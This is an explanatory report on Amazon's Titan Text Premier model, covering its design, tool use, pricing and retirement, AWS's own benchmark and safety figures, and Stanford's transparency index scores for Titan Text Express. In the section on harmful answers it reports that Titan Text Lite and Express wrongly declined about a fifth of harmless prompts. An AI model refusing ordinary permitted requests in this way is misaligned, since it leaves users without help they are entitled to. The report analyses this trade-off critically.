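# Amazon Titan Text Premier and Amazon's transparency reporting on its Titan models

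## What Titan Text Premier was and how it worked

Amazon released Titan Text Premier, a large language model, on May 7, 2024. A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Premier was the most capable of the three Titan Text models; the other two were Titan Text Lite and Titan Text Express. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, sold all three to businesses only through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock lets customers send text to a model and get text back without having to run the model or the computers it runs on.

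Titan Text ran only on Bedrock, so outsiders could never inspect the model. Most of what they know about its design comes from its AI Service Card, *Amazon Titan Text Premier*. Service Cards are public documents in which AWS describes a service's intended uses, limits, design and test results.

### The Titan Text family

Amazon announced Bedrock and Titan on April 13, 2023, in *AWS Announces New Tools for Building with Generative AI* (Sivasubramanian, 2023), written by the AWS vice president in charge of data and machine learning. Bedrock was in limited preview. AWS had shown Titan to only "a few customers" and promised a wider release in the coming months. The first two Titan models were a text generator and an embeddings model, which turns text into numbers for use in search.

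Bedrock became generally available on September 28, 2023, while the Titan text model was still in private preview. *Amazon Bedrock is GA*, an account of the release by a developer, Durner, also reproduces an AWS notice that Titan Text Large had been renamed "Titan Text G1 - Express" as of September 18. AWS (2023) announced the general release of Express and Lite in five regions on November 29. Premier followed in May 2024, initially only in the Northern Virginia region (AWS, 2024).

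The comparison below draws on the *Amazon Titan Text models* page of AWS's Bedrock user guide and on the AWS product page for Titan. Context length is the maximum combined length of a request and its answer.

| Model | General release | Context length (tokens) | Languages | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Text Lite | November 29, 2023 | 4K | English | Yes |
| Titan Text Express | November 29, 2023 | 8K | English; 100 or more others in preview | Yes |
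| Titan Text Premier | May 7, 2024 | 32K | English | In preview |

### How the model produced text

Titan models write one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, about six characters by AWS's account, or roughly an English word and the space after it. Given the customer's text (the prompt), the model computes the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until no candidate is probable enough or the output reaches its maximum length. The generated text is called the completion.

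The model runs this loop using probabilities about which tokens follow which, and it doesn't look anything up. AWS warns customers that it is no substitute for a document database. In one AWS example, a user asks who Nellan Mollan is, a name AWS invented, and Titan Text may answer that Nellan Mollan is a Swedish artist and designer with an innovative approach to fashion and textiles. A sentence like that is likely to follow such a question whether or not the person exists.

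AWS describes three stages of development. In pre-training, the model learned its probabilities from a large body of unlabelled text drawn from licensed and proprietary data, open source datasets and publicly available data. The card names no individual dataset. After pre-training alone, a model can continue a text plausibly but will not reliably follow instructions, so AWS adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in two further stages. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good completions. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge completions and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

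In the third stage, AWS tuned safety filters without changing the model's weights. These filters check the prompt before the model processes it and the completion afterwards, looking for things such as private information and profanity. A refusal from Titan Text could therefore come from either the trained model or a filter.

### One request, step by step

AWS's *Build generative AI applications with Amazon Titan Text Premier* presents a sample application that answers questions about books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. One suggested question is which guest Mr. Bingley admires at the ball in Meryton in *Pride and Prejudice*. AWS lists six steps for any request to Titan Text. For this question, they would be as follows.

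1. Titan Text receives the question, either from the Bedrock website or from the customer's own software through an API, a programming interface.
2. It filters the prompt for safety, fairness and AWS's other design goals.
3. It adds whatever the customer's chosen features require. Here that means passages about the ball, fetched from the store of books and placed in the prompt beside the question.
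4. The model generates a completion, token by token, from this longer prompt.
5. It filters the completion.
6. It returns the result.

The third step is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which fetches passages from a document store and has the model answer from them. The model still works by predicting the next token. But once the prompt contains Austen's account of the ball, "Jane Bennet" becomes a far more probable continuation, and the answer no longer depends on how well the training data covered the novel. The application can also cite its source, which is in the prompt. If the search retrieves the wrong chapter, though, RAG doesn't help, and AWS cautions that answers with RAG can still contain errors.

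Bedrock returns a code with the text to show why the completion ended. AWS's programming reference, also titled *Amazon Titan Text models*, lists codes for a response that finished normally, reached the length limit, met a stopping rule or had content filtered out. *Amazon Titan Text Express*, a thread on Amazon's support forum, AWS re:Post, contains an example of filtering, though it concerns Express and not Premier. A customer who had read that Express accepted languages other than English tried French and received an apology that the model was for English-only applications, along with the code for filtered content. A second customer reported the same error. The code points to a filter as the cause, so the reply is not evidence of how well Express itself handled French.

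Customers could influence the fourth step through four settings. Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on the", and the model's probabilities for the next token are 50% for "mat", 25% for "sofa", 15% for "floor", 7% for "roof" and 3% for "moon".

Top p shortens the list of candidates. At a top p of 0.9, the software keeps the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at most 0.9, which leaves "mat", "sofa" and "floor". At 0.5, only "mat" remains. Temperature, which ranges from 0 to 1 for Titan, changes the candidates' probabilities. AWS gives no formula in the card, but in the usual one the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "mat" rises to 73% and "moon" falls to about 0.3%, and close to 0 the software picks "mat" almost every time.

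The other two settings control where the text ends. Response length sets the maximum number of tokens, which can cut the text off mid-sentence. A stop sequence is a string of characters that halts generation when it appears, so a customer who wants a single sentence can use a full stop as the stop sequence.

Premier's defaults were a temperature of 0.7 and a top p of 0.9. AWS (2024) used a temperature of 0 and a limit of 256 tokens in a launch demonstration where Premier summarized a blog post. A temperature of 0 is reasonable for a summary because a business usually wants the same input to give the same output.

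### What set Premier apart

The most visible difference from Express was the 32K context, four times as long. At six characters a token, it holds about 190,000 characters, or roughly a hundred pages of a book. Retrieved passages and any worked examples in the customer's prompt take up some of that space. Conversation history takes up more as a chat continues, because the application gives the model its memory by including recent exchanges in each new prompt.

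Premier officially supported fewer languages than Express. AWS trained it on multilingual text, and it could translate, but AWS intended its safety features for English only and advised customers to carefully check anything in other languages.

A less visible difference was that AWS trained Premier on the prompt formats used by two Bedrock tools for building applications. Knowledge Bases handles the document store and retrieval for RAG, and Agents connects a model to other software. Each wraps the user's words in its own prompt format. AWS said it trained Premier this way because customers named RAG as a key part of what they were building. A model without such training can still work with the tools, but it is more likely to miss instructions in the prompt or to reply in a form that the surrounding software cannot use.

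Agents depends on what Amazon calls orchestration, in which a model chooses and calls outside software tools to finish a user's task. The Service Card gives the example of a travel assistant. The customer, say a travel agency, has given the model access to an API that retrieves flights, and a user asks about the options for flying from Paris to Tokyo. The model must first determine that the question requires the flight API, since the model itself contains no timetable. The API's description lists a departure date as a required input, which the user has not given, so the model outputs a question requesting it. Once the user supplies the date, the model composes the call. Agents can carry out such calls automatically, without custom code from the customer. The flight data then goes into the prompt, and the model uses it to write the answer.

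The model still produces text from a prompt at each turn, but some of that text is now an instruction to other software, so mistakes can do more harm. A wrong date in an API call retrieves the wrong flights, which is worse than a clumsy sentence in a summary. AWS breaks tool use down into deciding whether a tool is needed, which one to use, what inputs to give it, and what to ask the user along the way. AWS says that after training for this, Premier could use tools whose descriptions it had not seen before.

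Customers could also fine-tune Premier on their own labelled examples, though this feature was only in preview at launch. Each fine-tuned model was available only to the customer who made it. Fine-tuning can weaken the safety behaviour a developer has trained into a model. AWS said its adaptation method kept such changes small, but it still told customers to test the result themselves.

### Price, indemnity and the sales pitch

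AWS aimed the Titan Text family at routine business writing. The longest worked example in Premier's Service Card is a shop that turns lists of product features into catalogue entries, in this case for kitchen trash bags. AWS names Express, not Premier, as the model for this job. At launch, AWS presented Premier as good value rather than as a rival to the strongest models of the day. It compared Premier with two "price-comparable" models, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, neither of which was its maker's best by then.

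Amazon also promoted Premier's integration with Bedrock, where the model partly competed with others that Amazon offered. Amazon (2023) had advertised that moving between Bedrock's models, which included those of Anthropic, Meta and Cohere, was "as easy as an API call". AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* shows that Knowledge Bases and Agents both supported Anthropic's Claude 2.1 from December 2023, months before Premier existed. Premier's advantage was that it had been trained for the tools' formats, which is a difference of degree.

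Amazon also promised to cover the cost if a third party claimed that a generally available Titan model or its output infringed copyright, provided the customer had used the model responsibly. In the Service Card, AWS describes its indemnity for outputs as uncapped and extends its standard indemnity to claims about the training data. Corporate lawyers may have cared more about this protection than about a few points on a benchmark. It also partly made up for the thin account of the training data, because customers who couldn't check what went into a model had good reason to want someone else to bear the risk.

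Premier's launch price is hard to establish. The launch post contains no price and refers readers to Bedrock's pricing page, as does the equivalent post for the smaller models, AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator, Multimodal Embeddings, and Text models are now available*. AWS's Service Card lists Lite as the least expensive per request, followed by Express and then Premier. Dollar figures come from third parties, which disagree about Express. The table compares Wring's *AWS Bedrock Pricing Guide* with LLMReference's *Amazon Titan Text G1* and TokenCalc's *Amazon.Titan Text Express*, and includes the cost of a sample 6,000-token request with a 500-token completion.

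| Price list | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Sample request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wring | Premier | $0.50 | $1.50 | 0.38 cents |
| Wring | Express | $0.20 | $0.60 | 0.15 cents |
| LLMReference | Express | $0.80 | $1.60 | 0.56 cents |
| TokenCalc | Express | $1.30 | $1.70 | 0.87 cents |

Only Wring's figures match AWS's ranking of the models by price. The other two lists make Express more expensive than Premier. TokenCalc also lists a 42K-token context for Express, while AWS gives 8K, so the rest of its entry may also be wrong. All three lists could have been correct at different times if AWS cut the price of Express. The ranking is reliable, but the amounts are only a rough guide, putting the price at a fraction of a cent for a prompt several thousand words long.

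### Replacement by Nova, and present status

In December 2024 Amazon introduced the Nova family of models, which took Titan Text's place in its range. AWS's change log records no new Titan text generator after Premier. Nova 2 Lite, a low-cost model that AWS launched on December 2, 2025, has a context of one million tokens, about thirty times Titan Text Premier's. Nova also had a Premier model, which is easy to confuse with Titan's. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) gives September 14, 2026 as the scheduled end of life for Nova Premier.

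No retirement date for Titan Text Premier has come to light. AWS keeps a model on Bedrock for at least twelve months, so the earliest Premier could have been retired was May 2025. Before retirement, a model spends at least six months in a state called Legacy, when it is closed to new customers. In spring 2026, the table in AWS's *Model lifecycle* was meant to list only models in or near that state, leaving out active and retired ones. Premier is not in the table, which is consistent with its being either active or retired. A later version, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, adds a list of retired models, but the earliest retirement on it is from July 2026, so a model that AWS withdrew in 2025 would not appear in either version.

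The spring 2026 table still listed Titan Text Large, the old name of Express, with an end-of-life date of October 27, 2025, although the table's own rule should have excluded it. This entry is the closest thing to a dated notice, but it gives no date for Premier. Its model ID also differs from the one Express used after its general release, so the date may apply only to the preview version.

Amazon probably retired Premier between May 2025 and spring 2026, since it had moved on to Nova and was phasing out at least one older Titan text model. The user guide's description of Premier is little help, because it still lists fine-tuning as a preview feature, as in May 2024. AWS customers can use Bedrock's GetFoundationModel call to check the lifecycle state of any model it still offers.

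## What Amazon's tests of Titan Text Premier show

Amazon published two sets of results when it released Premier. In the launch post, AWS compared the model with two rivals on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The Service Card covers accuracy, fairness and safety, but doesn't include rivals' scores. Amazon produced all of Premier's figures itself.

### The launch benchmarks

The table below reproduces the scores from AWS's launch post and adds a short description of each test. The number in brackets is how many worked examples the prompt contained before the test question.

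| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Premier | Gemini Pro 1.0 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.4% (5) | 71.8% (5) | 70.0% (5) |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene | 92.6% (10) | 84.7% (10) | 85.5% (10) |
| DROP | Answer questions about a passage, often by counting or arithmetic | 77.9 (3) | 74.1 (variable) | 64.1 (3) |
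| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve problems that take several steps | 73.7% (3) | 75.0% (3) | not published |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer multiple-choice school science questions | 85.8% (5) | not published | 85.2% (25) |
| RACE-H | Answer reading questions from high school English exams | 89.7% (5) | not published | not published |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 64.6% (0) | not published | not published |

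DROP uses an F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. On BIG-Bench Hard, the worked examples include the reasoning behind each answer, which prompts the model to write out its own reasoning.

Premier scores higher in six of the table's eight comparisons with rival models, but some of the gaps are tiny. On MMLU, all three models score within two points of each other. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so Premier's lead of 0.6 points over GPT-3.5 comes to about seven questions. Premier has a clear lead only on HellaSwag and DROP.

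The reported test setups differ in two of the eight comparisons. On ARC-Challenge, Premier was given five examples and GPT-3.5 was given 25. This probably put Premier at a disadvantage, since extra examples usually help a model. On DROP, Gemini was given a variable number of examples.

A bigger problem is that AWS seems to have taken the rivals' scores from their makers' publications instead of running the models itself, since the other six cells are labeled "not published". In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), a report on Titan's successors, Amazon took most rivals' scores from their makers but measured some itself and marked which ones.

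One model can get very different scores from different testers. AWS lists GPT-3.5 at 85.5% on HellaSwag, but it scored 60.1% in *LLMRank* (2025), a paper on choosing the right model for each query. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 has 70.0% in AWS's table, 67.8% in *LLMRank* and 50.4% in *LoRA Land* (2024), a report on fine-tuned models. The testers may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, worded the prompts differently or marked the answers differently. GPT-3.5's two HellaSwag scores are 25 points apart, which makes Premier's seven-point lead on that test look much less secure.

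AWS chose those rivals for their price. LLM Reference's *Titan Text Premier on AWS Bedrock* gives the same price for Premier as Wring does. AWS gave no prices for the other two models, so readers had to look them up to check the claim.

The strongest models of May 2024 were well ahead of all three. Testers' methods differ so much that the fairest way to compare Premier with OpenAI's GPT-4, by then more than a year old, is to compare each with GPT-3.5. *LLMRank* found that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 17 points on MMLU, 13 on ARC-Challenge and 26 on HellaSwag, and *LoRA Land* found a gap of 27 points on MMLU. By AWS's own figures, Premier beat GPT-3.5 by 0.4, 0.6 and 7 points on the same three tests. That puts Premier near GPT-3.5 and far below GPT-4 on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Even GPT-4 is a lenient comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer flagships, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude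 3 Opus.

### Accuracy, bias and robustness

AWS marketed Premier largely for RAG and orchestration, but the results for both are in the Service Card, not the launch table. For RAG, AWS reports a correctness of 85%, a faithfulness to the retrieved passages of 94% and a citation accuracy of 89%. If AWS scored whole answers, then at least 9% of them (94 minus 85) were faithful to the passages but still wrong, presumably because the passages were incomplete or irrelevant. A customer can reduce such errors by improving the document store. Citation errors are harder to work around, because a careful user would rely on the citations to catch the other mistakes. AWS doesn't name the datasets and says only that they cover a wide range of domains.

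AWS describes the orchestration test in more detail. Testers followed set scenarios in conversation with the model and judged whether it reached the goal, including whether it called the right APIs. The benchmark had 176 conversations, which required up to ten actions from the model and up to nine inputs from the user. Premier succeeded in 84% of them, or about 148. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 78% to 89%.

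That score may understate how accurately the model performs each action, because one mistake can spoil a long task. If a task takes ten actions and errors are independent, a model has to get each action right 98.3% of the time to complete 84% of tasks. Even so, a travel agency that saw 28 failures in 176 conversations would want a person to check the bookings.

Most of the card's other scores come from public datasets. Premier got 90% on BoolQ, a set of about 16,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether France has both a prime minister and a president. This score is little help in ranking Premier because other models' scores are so close to it. *LoRA Land* reports 87.0% for GPT-3.5, 91.1% for GPT-4, and 90.9% for a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. AWS lists the result under general knowledge, but BoolQ comes with a Wikipedia passage for each question. AWS does not specify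 whether it put the passages in the prompt. If it did, the test measured reading comprehension more than knowledge.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, tests for stereotypes about nine attributes, including age, gender and religion. Many of its questions are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a passage might mention a girl and a boy in a math class, followed by the question "Who is bad at math?" The correct answer is that there is no way to know. Premier's accuracy was 91%, and its bias score on ambiguous questions was 4.6%, on a scale from -100% to 100% where zero is neutral.

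Premier's score of 4.6% is close to neutral partly because the model made few errors. AWS gives no formula in the card, but the benchmark's usual formula for ambiguous questions multiplies the error rate by (2*b* − 1), where *b* is the share of errors that match the stereotype. If Premier's error rate on these questions was 9%, the same as overall, the score means that about three-quarters of its errors followed the stereotype.

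The lowest accuracy in the card is 72%, on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have sorted into categories such as threat and insult. AWS cites this score as an example of Titan performing well on common types of toxicity. Testers normally use the dataset to see whether a model can recognize toxic comments, which is a different skill from not writing them. If the question was whether each comment was toxic, random guessing would have scored about 50%.

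AWS also tested whether the model was robust to slight changes in wording. It made small changes to each prompt that kept the meaning, and counted a question as correct only if the model got every version right. Suppose each question has five versions and a model answers 95% of all versions correctly. Under this strict rule, it scores 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, if its mistakes are scattered at random, and 0.95 if they all fall on the same few questions.

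Under this rule, Premier scored 0.96 on IMDB Review, where it had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It scored 0.80 on NaturalQuestions in the "open-book" setting, where the prompt includes a text to answer from. AWS doesn't report Premier's accuracy on the unaltered questions, so readers can't tell how much of the shortfall on NaturalQuestions came from the changes in wording.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

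AWS reports two error rates together because a model that refuses every request will never give a harmful answer. The first is how often the model produces harmful content in a test that includes prompts designed to elicit violence, insults, stereotypes and the like. The second is how often it wrongly declines a harmless prompt. AWS also published both rates for Lite and Express.

The table applies these rates to a hypothetical customer who receives 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them hostile. It treats the first rate as a share of hostile prompts, though AWS's wording leaves this unclear.

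| Model | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts declined | Harmful answers, imaginary customer | Needless refusals, imaginary customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Text Lite | 0.41% | 21.00% | 4 | 20,790 |
| Titan Text Express | 0.14% | 19.65% | 1 | 19,450 |
| Titan Text Premier | 0.68% | 2.1% | 7 | 2,080 |

By these figures, Premier would give five or six more harmful answers than Express and about 17,400 fewer needless refusals, or roughly 3,200 fewer refusals for each extra harmful answer. Lite would give more harmful answers and more needless refusals than Express.

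How good this trade is depends heavily on who uses the application. If half the requests were hostile, the customer would avoid only about 30 refusals for each extra harmful answer. Premier's balance is plainly better for an office tool that summarizes emails, since a tool that refuses a fifth of ordinary requests is barely usable. The choice is harder for a public chatbot that strangers will try to provoke.

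It is uncertain how much of the difference came from the models. The test sets are private, and AWS does not say that it used the same prompts for all three. In *AI Safety Summit*, a statement of its safety practices, Amazon wrote that its test datasets develop alongside the model and that "each test result is a function of both the model and dataset used". A newer dataset with fewer borderline questions would by itself lower the refusal rate. Still, the ninefold drop is large, and harmful answers rose, as one would expect if AWS had loosened an overcautious system. Premier probably did refuse much less often than Express, but the exact ratio is not very reliable.

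AWS gives less evidence for two other safety claims. It had a team of evaluators repeatedly try to provoke bad answers from Premier (red-teaming), and reports that each round, with the fixes that followed, reduced "highly undesired completions" by 3.5% on average. If that is a relative reduction, ten rounds would remove only about 30% of them. AWS gives neither the number of rounds nor the starting level. AWS also says it has found no sign that Titan models make information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats easier to get than it already is through web searches, science articles and paid experts, but it describes no test for this.

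### What outsiders could check

While Premier was available, any Bedrock customer could have rerun the tests that use public data. These are the seven in the launch table, along with BoolQ, BBQ, CivilComments, NaturalQuestions and IMDB Review. Their scores probably wouldn't have matched Amazon's exactly, because neither the launch post nor the card includes the full test prompts. AWS cautions that formatting assumptions in HELM, the Stanford testing software it used, affect Titan's results. Customers also couldn't have learned from a rerun whether Premier had been trained on the test questions, because AWS doesn't name any of the training datasets.

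Outsiders could not repeat the RAG, orchestration or harmlessness tests, because AWS neither released nor named the data. They also could not repeat the red-teaming or the human ratings of Premier's answers, which AWS describes without giving any scores. Readers therefore have to trust AWS's own results for RAG and orchestration, the two abilities it promoted most.

The Service Card is also carelessly edited. Its scope line gives the right date, May 7, 2024, but names the wrong product, Titan Image Generator. A similar line appears in AWS's *Titan Image Generator*, so AWS probably reused a template. In three paragraphs about Premier's limitations, the ends of sentences are swapped. The paragraph on context size goes from "the amount" straight into advice about safeguards. The orchestration result appears under the robustness heading. A copy with a 2025 copyright date still has all these errors.

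None of those slips affects a score, but another affects how readers would interpret the BBQ bias score. AWS writes that answering "girl" to "who is bad at math?" pushes the score towards +100%, while answering "boy" to "who is good at math?" pushes it towards -100%. Both answers express the same stereotype, so both should push the score up. If AWS had calculated the score as it describes, the two kinds of stereotyped answer would have cancelled each other out. The mistake is more likely to be in the text, since HELM automates the scoring, but the card doesn't include enough information to confirm this.

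There is no known independent test of Premier. The natural place for one was HELM, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) describes in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* as open source software for testing models in a standard way, with public leaderboards. CRFM's *HELM Lite*, which introduced a lighter version of the tests in December 2023, lists models from eleven developers but none from Amazon, although Titan Text Express and Titan Text Lite had been on general release for almost three weeks.

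*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), a later study that used HELM, lists every model it evaluated. The list has well over a hundred models, including Gemini 1.0 Pro and several versions of GPT-3.5, the two rivals in AWS's launch table, but none from Amazon. HELM's leaderboards stopped taking new evaluations on June 1, 2026, under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, so Stanford will not be adding Premier.

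Neither of two other outside papers is known to cover Titan Text Premier. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, some models' answers identified them as Amazon Titan. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two of these models, under the code names cobalt-exp-beta-v1 and cobalt-exp-beta-v2, but nothing identifies either as Premier. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) put 250 prompts to each of 20 commercial models and checked the 5,000 responses against safety policies. The three Amazon models it tested were Nova Premier, Nova Pro and Nova Lite.

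## How Stanford's index scored Amazon's report on Titan Text Express

Amazon chose what to include in Premier's Service Card. For the smaller Titan Text Express, it also answered 100 questions that outsiders wrote for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton use the index to score AI companies on how much they disclose about their main foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The score measures only disclosure, so a company can score well with a weak or unsafe model if it is open about it.

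### How the index worked

Each of the 100 questions, called indicators, has a yes-or-no answer and is worth one point, so a company earns as much for stating that its model accepts text as for disclosing where its training data came from. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) sorts the indicators into three domains. The 32 upstream indicators concern what went into a model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 33 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and the 35 downstream indicators concern its release and use.

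For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers scored ten companies on information that was public by September 15. They searched for the information themselves, following a fixed protocol. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 85.2% of the time, which corresponds to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled disagreements by discussion and gave each company two weeks to contest its scores.

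The May 2024 edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), kept the same indicators and standards, but the researchers asked companies to report the information instead of searching for it themselves. They approached 19 companies, and 14 agreed. In February 2024, each company named its flagship model and submitted a report covering all 100 indicators. Two researchers again scored every item independently in March, agreeing on 85.3% of 1,400 decisions and leaving 206 to discuss. In April, companies contested their scores by email and video call, and could add information to gain points. The researchers published the reports in May, after each company had approved its own.

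With about 15 debatable items per company, a gap of two or three points between companies means little.

Amazon named Express as its flagship model. The index's researchers had advised companies to weigh resources spent, capability and social impact when choosing a flagship, but they couldn't check the choice and acknowledged that a company might pick whichever model it had documented best. There is no sign that Amazon did so, since Express was the most capable Titan Text model on general release in February 2024. None of the scores below are for Premier, which came out three months later.

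### Where the 41 points came from

Express scored 41 out of 100, against an average of 58. Only Adept, a startup, scored lower, at 33. The highest score was 85, for StarCoder, a code-writing model from BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow.

The table breaks down Amazon's scores in both editions. The May figures for individual subjects are the October scores plus the changes that Bommasani and colleagues reported. The grouped rows are derived from the domain totals.

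| Domain | Subject | Indicators | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Data | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Upstream | Data labor | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Upstream | Computing power | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Upstream | Methods | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Upstream | Access to data; privacy and copyright safeguards | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Model | Basics | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Model | Access | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model | Capabilities | 5 | 1 | 4 |
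| Model | Risks | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Model | Mitigations | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Model | Limitations, trustworthiness, running speed and cost | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Downstream | Distribution | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Downstream | Usage policy | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Downstream | Feedback | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Downstream | Impact | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Downstream | Model behavior policy, user interface, user data, updates, documentation | 13 | 2 | 10 |
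| | **Total** | **100** | **12** | **41** |

Amazon's May total was made up of 3 points upstream, 19 on the model and 19 downstream. The average company earned 46%, 61% and 65% of the available points in those domains, so Amazon trailed the average by about 12 points upstream, one on the model and four downstream.

Amazon scored highest on what customers need to know before they buy: what the model is, what it can do, how they may use it and what happens to their data. Other companies also did well on these subjects. The average was 89% for both basics and capabilities, and the researchers point out that disclosing this information is easy and makes a model more attractive to customers. Amazon also did reasonably well at disclosing the model's weaknesses. It earned four of the seven points for limitations, trustworthiness, and running speed and cost. Limitations has only three indicators,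 so at least one point came from the other areas.

The zeros on data and computing power are harder to excuse. The averages in those categories were 34% and 51%. Writer, a much smaller company, disclosed that it had trained its models on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. One computing indicator requires only the name of the hardware's owner, which the researchers would not infer, however obvious it was. One sentence would presumably have earned that point, but Amazon, which rents out computers, missed it too.

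Amazon's zero on impact is less informative about Amazon because the average was only 15% and no company scored on four of the seven indicators, which cover affected industries, affected people, usage reports and geographic statistics. Amazon also missed the indicator for a mechanism that monitors how people use the model, although its report describes automated detection of abuse on Bedrock. That description may not have counted because it appeared elsewhere in the report, and the researchers credited only explicit claims that a disclosure met a given indicator.

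Amazon sells Titan to businesses, and companies that sell to businesses may give their customers information they don't publish. The index doesn't count this information. But Aleph Alpha, a German company that also sells mainly to businesses, finished in the top three, so the business model can't account for much of Amazon's low score.

### Three scoring decisions

One of Amazon's three upstream points was for model stages, the steps by which a developer builds a model. A company can earn this point by explaining that it pre-trained the model and then fine-tuned it, much as AWS does in Premier's Service Card. The point shows only that the outline of the process is public. Amazon scored nothing for disclosing what data or how much computing went into each stage.

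Amazon already had the point for describing its mitigations, the safeguards that reduce a model's risks, but it did not get the point for demonstrating them. A demonstration has to show a safeguard at work, and in October 2023 only Meta and OpenAI had provided one. Amazon gave the researchers previously unpublished text, which they still scored zero. The researchers say they rounded most half-points up, so the text probably fell well short. The published report includes the text, so readers can learn something from it.

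The third decision looks contradictory. Express scored 0 on the indicator for whether the developer evaluated the model for unintentional harm, such as bias, but 1 on the indicator for whether outsiders could reproduce that evaluation.

Both scores could be right if Amazon named public tests but did not report enough about the results. The researchers had previously given Cohere and AI21 Labs credit for reproducibility because they used a standard benchmark, Stanford's HELM. In the October 2023 edition, OpenAI's GPT-4 also scored 0 for evaluating intentional harm and 1 for the reproducibility of that evaluation. In the same edition, Titan Text got a point for third-party evaluation of its limitations but none for describing any limitations. The researchers apparently awarded the third-party evaluation point if outside testing was possible, since all nine companies whose models outsiders could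 query got it and Inflection, whose model they couldn't query, did not.

The scorers evidently judged each indicator separately, even where one seems to depend on another. Amazon received the reproducibility point although it had not published a full evaluation of harm, at least by the index's standard. The researchers also gave points for admitting a gap. OpenAI's only gain between the two editions came from clarifying that it had no way to detect text written by GPT-4. Amazon's score of 41 is best read as the number of topics on which it had made a sufficiently clear statement, and some of those statements may contain little information.

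### From 12 points to 41

Amazon came last in October 2023 with 12 points, none of them in the upstream category. These included points for stating the model's inputs and outputs, describing its capabilities and mitigations, and publishing terms of service, permitted uses and a policy on user data. Amazon kept all 12 points in May 2024.

Amazon objected to the October result in Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023), where spokesperson Nathan Strauss called it "premature" to judge Titan Text while the model was still in private preview. His objection was reasonable for the downstream domain. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that Amazon could not earn the two user interface points because it had no public interface before the cutoff. They also suggested that Amazon's zero on versions and updates might partly reflect the early stage of release. But a company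 can describe its training data while a model is in preview, and Amazon still scored zero for data after the release.

The index treats Express as a different model from the "Titan Text" in its October edition. They may be the same model, since AWS renamed Titan Text Large as Express three days after the cutoff for that edition. If so, the model barely changed between the two editions, and its score rose 29 points because more information about it was public.

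Amazon's report marks only five items as new, meaning that the information was not public before Amazon gave it to the index, either in the report or by updating its documentation during the process. Four of the five earned points. The average company made 16.6 new disclosures, worth 14.2 points. Without the points from new disclosures, Amazon would fall from 41 to 37 and the average company from 58 to about 44. The gap would shrink from 17 points to about 7, so new disclosures account for more than half of it. The next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that companies that engaged more with the process scored considerably higher.

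Amazon had already published part of some of the new material. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of Amazon's explanation of how its rules for users fit with its rules for the model's behavior. Amazon said that AWS may ask customers about their use of Bedrock and suspend those who will not comply with its terms. It began this answer by referring to what it had already stated in the Bedrock user guide.

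For the other 25 of the 29 points, either Amazon published the information between September 2023 and February 2024, or it was already public and the first edition's researchers missed it or gave no credit for it.

The timing suggests that the information was published between the two scorings. Express went on general release in that period, and a generally available product needs documentation, support and a working interface. The last row of the table, which covers those subjects, rose by eight points. Model basics, capabilities, risks, and the row that begins with limitations rose by a combined 12 points. Service Cards typically cover these subjects, and AWS's card for Titan Text is the most likely source of many of those 12 points, though a few may be among the four new disclosures.

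The card's exact date is unclear, but it almost certainly appeared after the October cutoff. In October, Titan Text scored zero on central documentation and on describing its limitations, and a Service Card provides both. Amazon contested some of its October scores, so it could have pointed to a card if one existed.

The change of method probably also helped Amazon's score. Its staff knew where to find every relevant sentence in the company's documentation, and they could argue their case over several weeks. The index scored the same model from OpenAI and the same model from AI21 Labs both times, so their results give a rough idea of how many points the change might have added. OpenAI gained one point. AI21 Labs rose from 25 in October to 75 in May, and new disclosures made up roughly half of its May score, or about 37 points. The other 38 points were 13 more than its October score.

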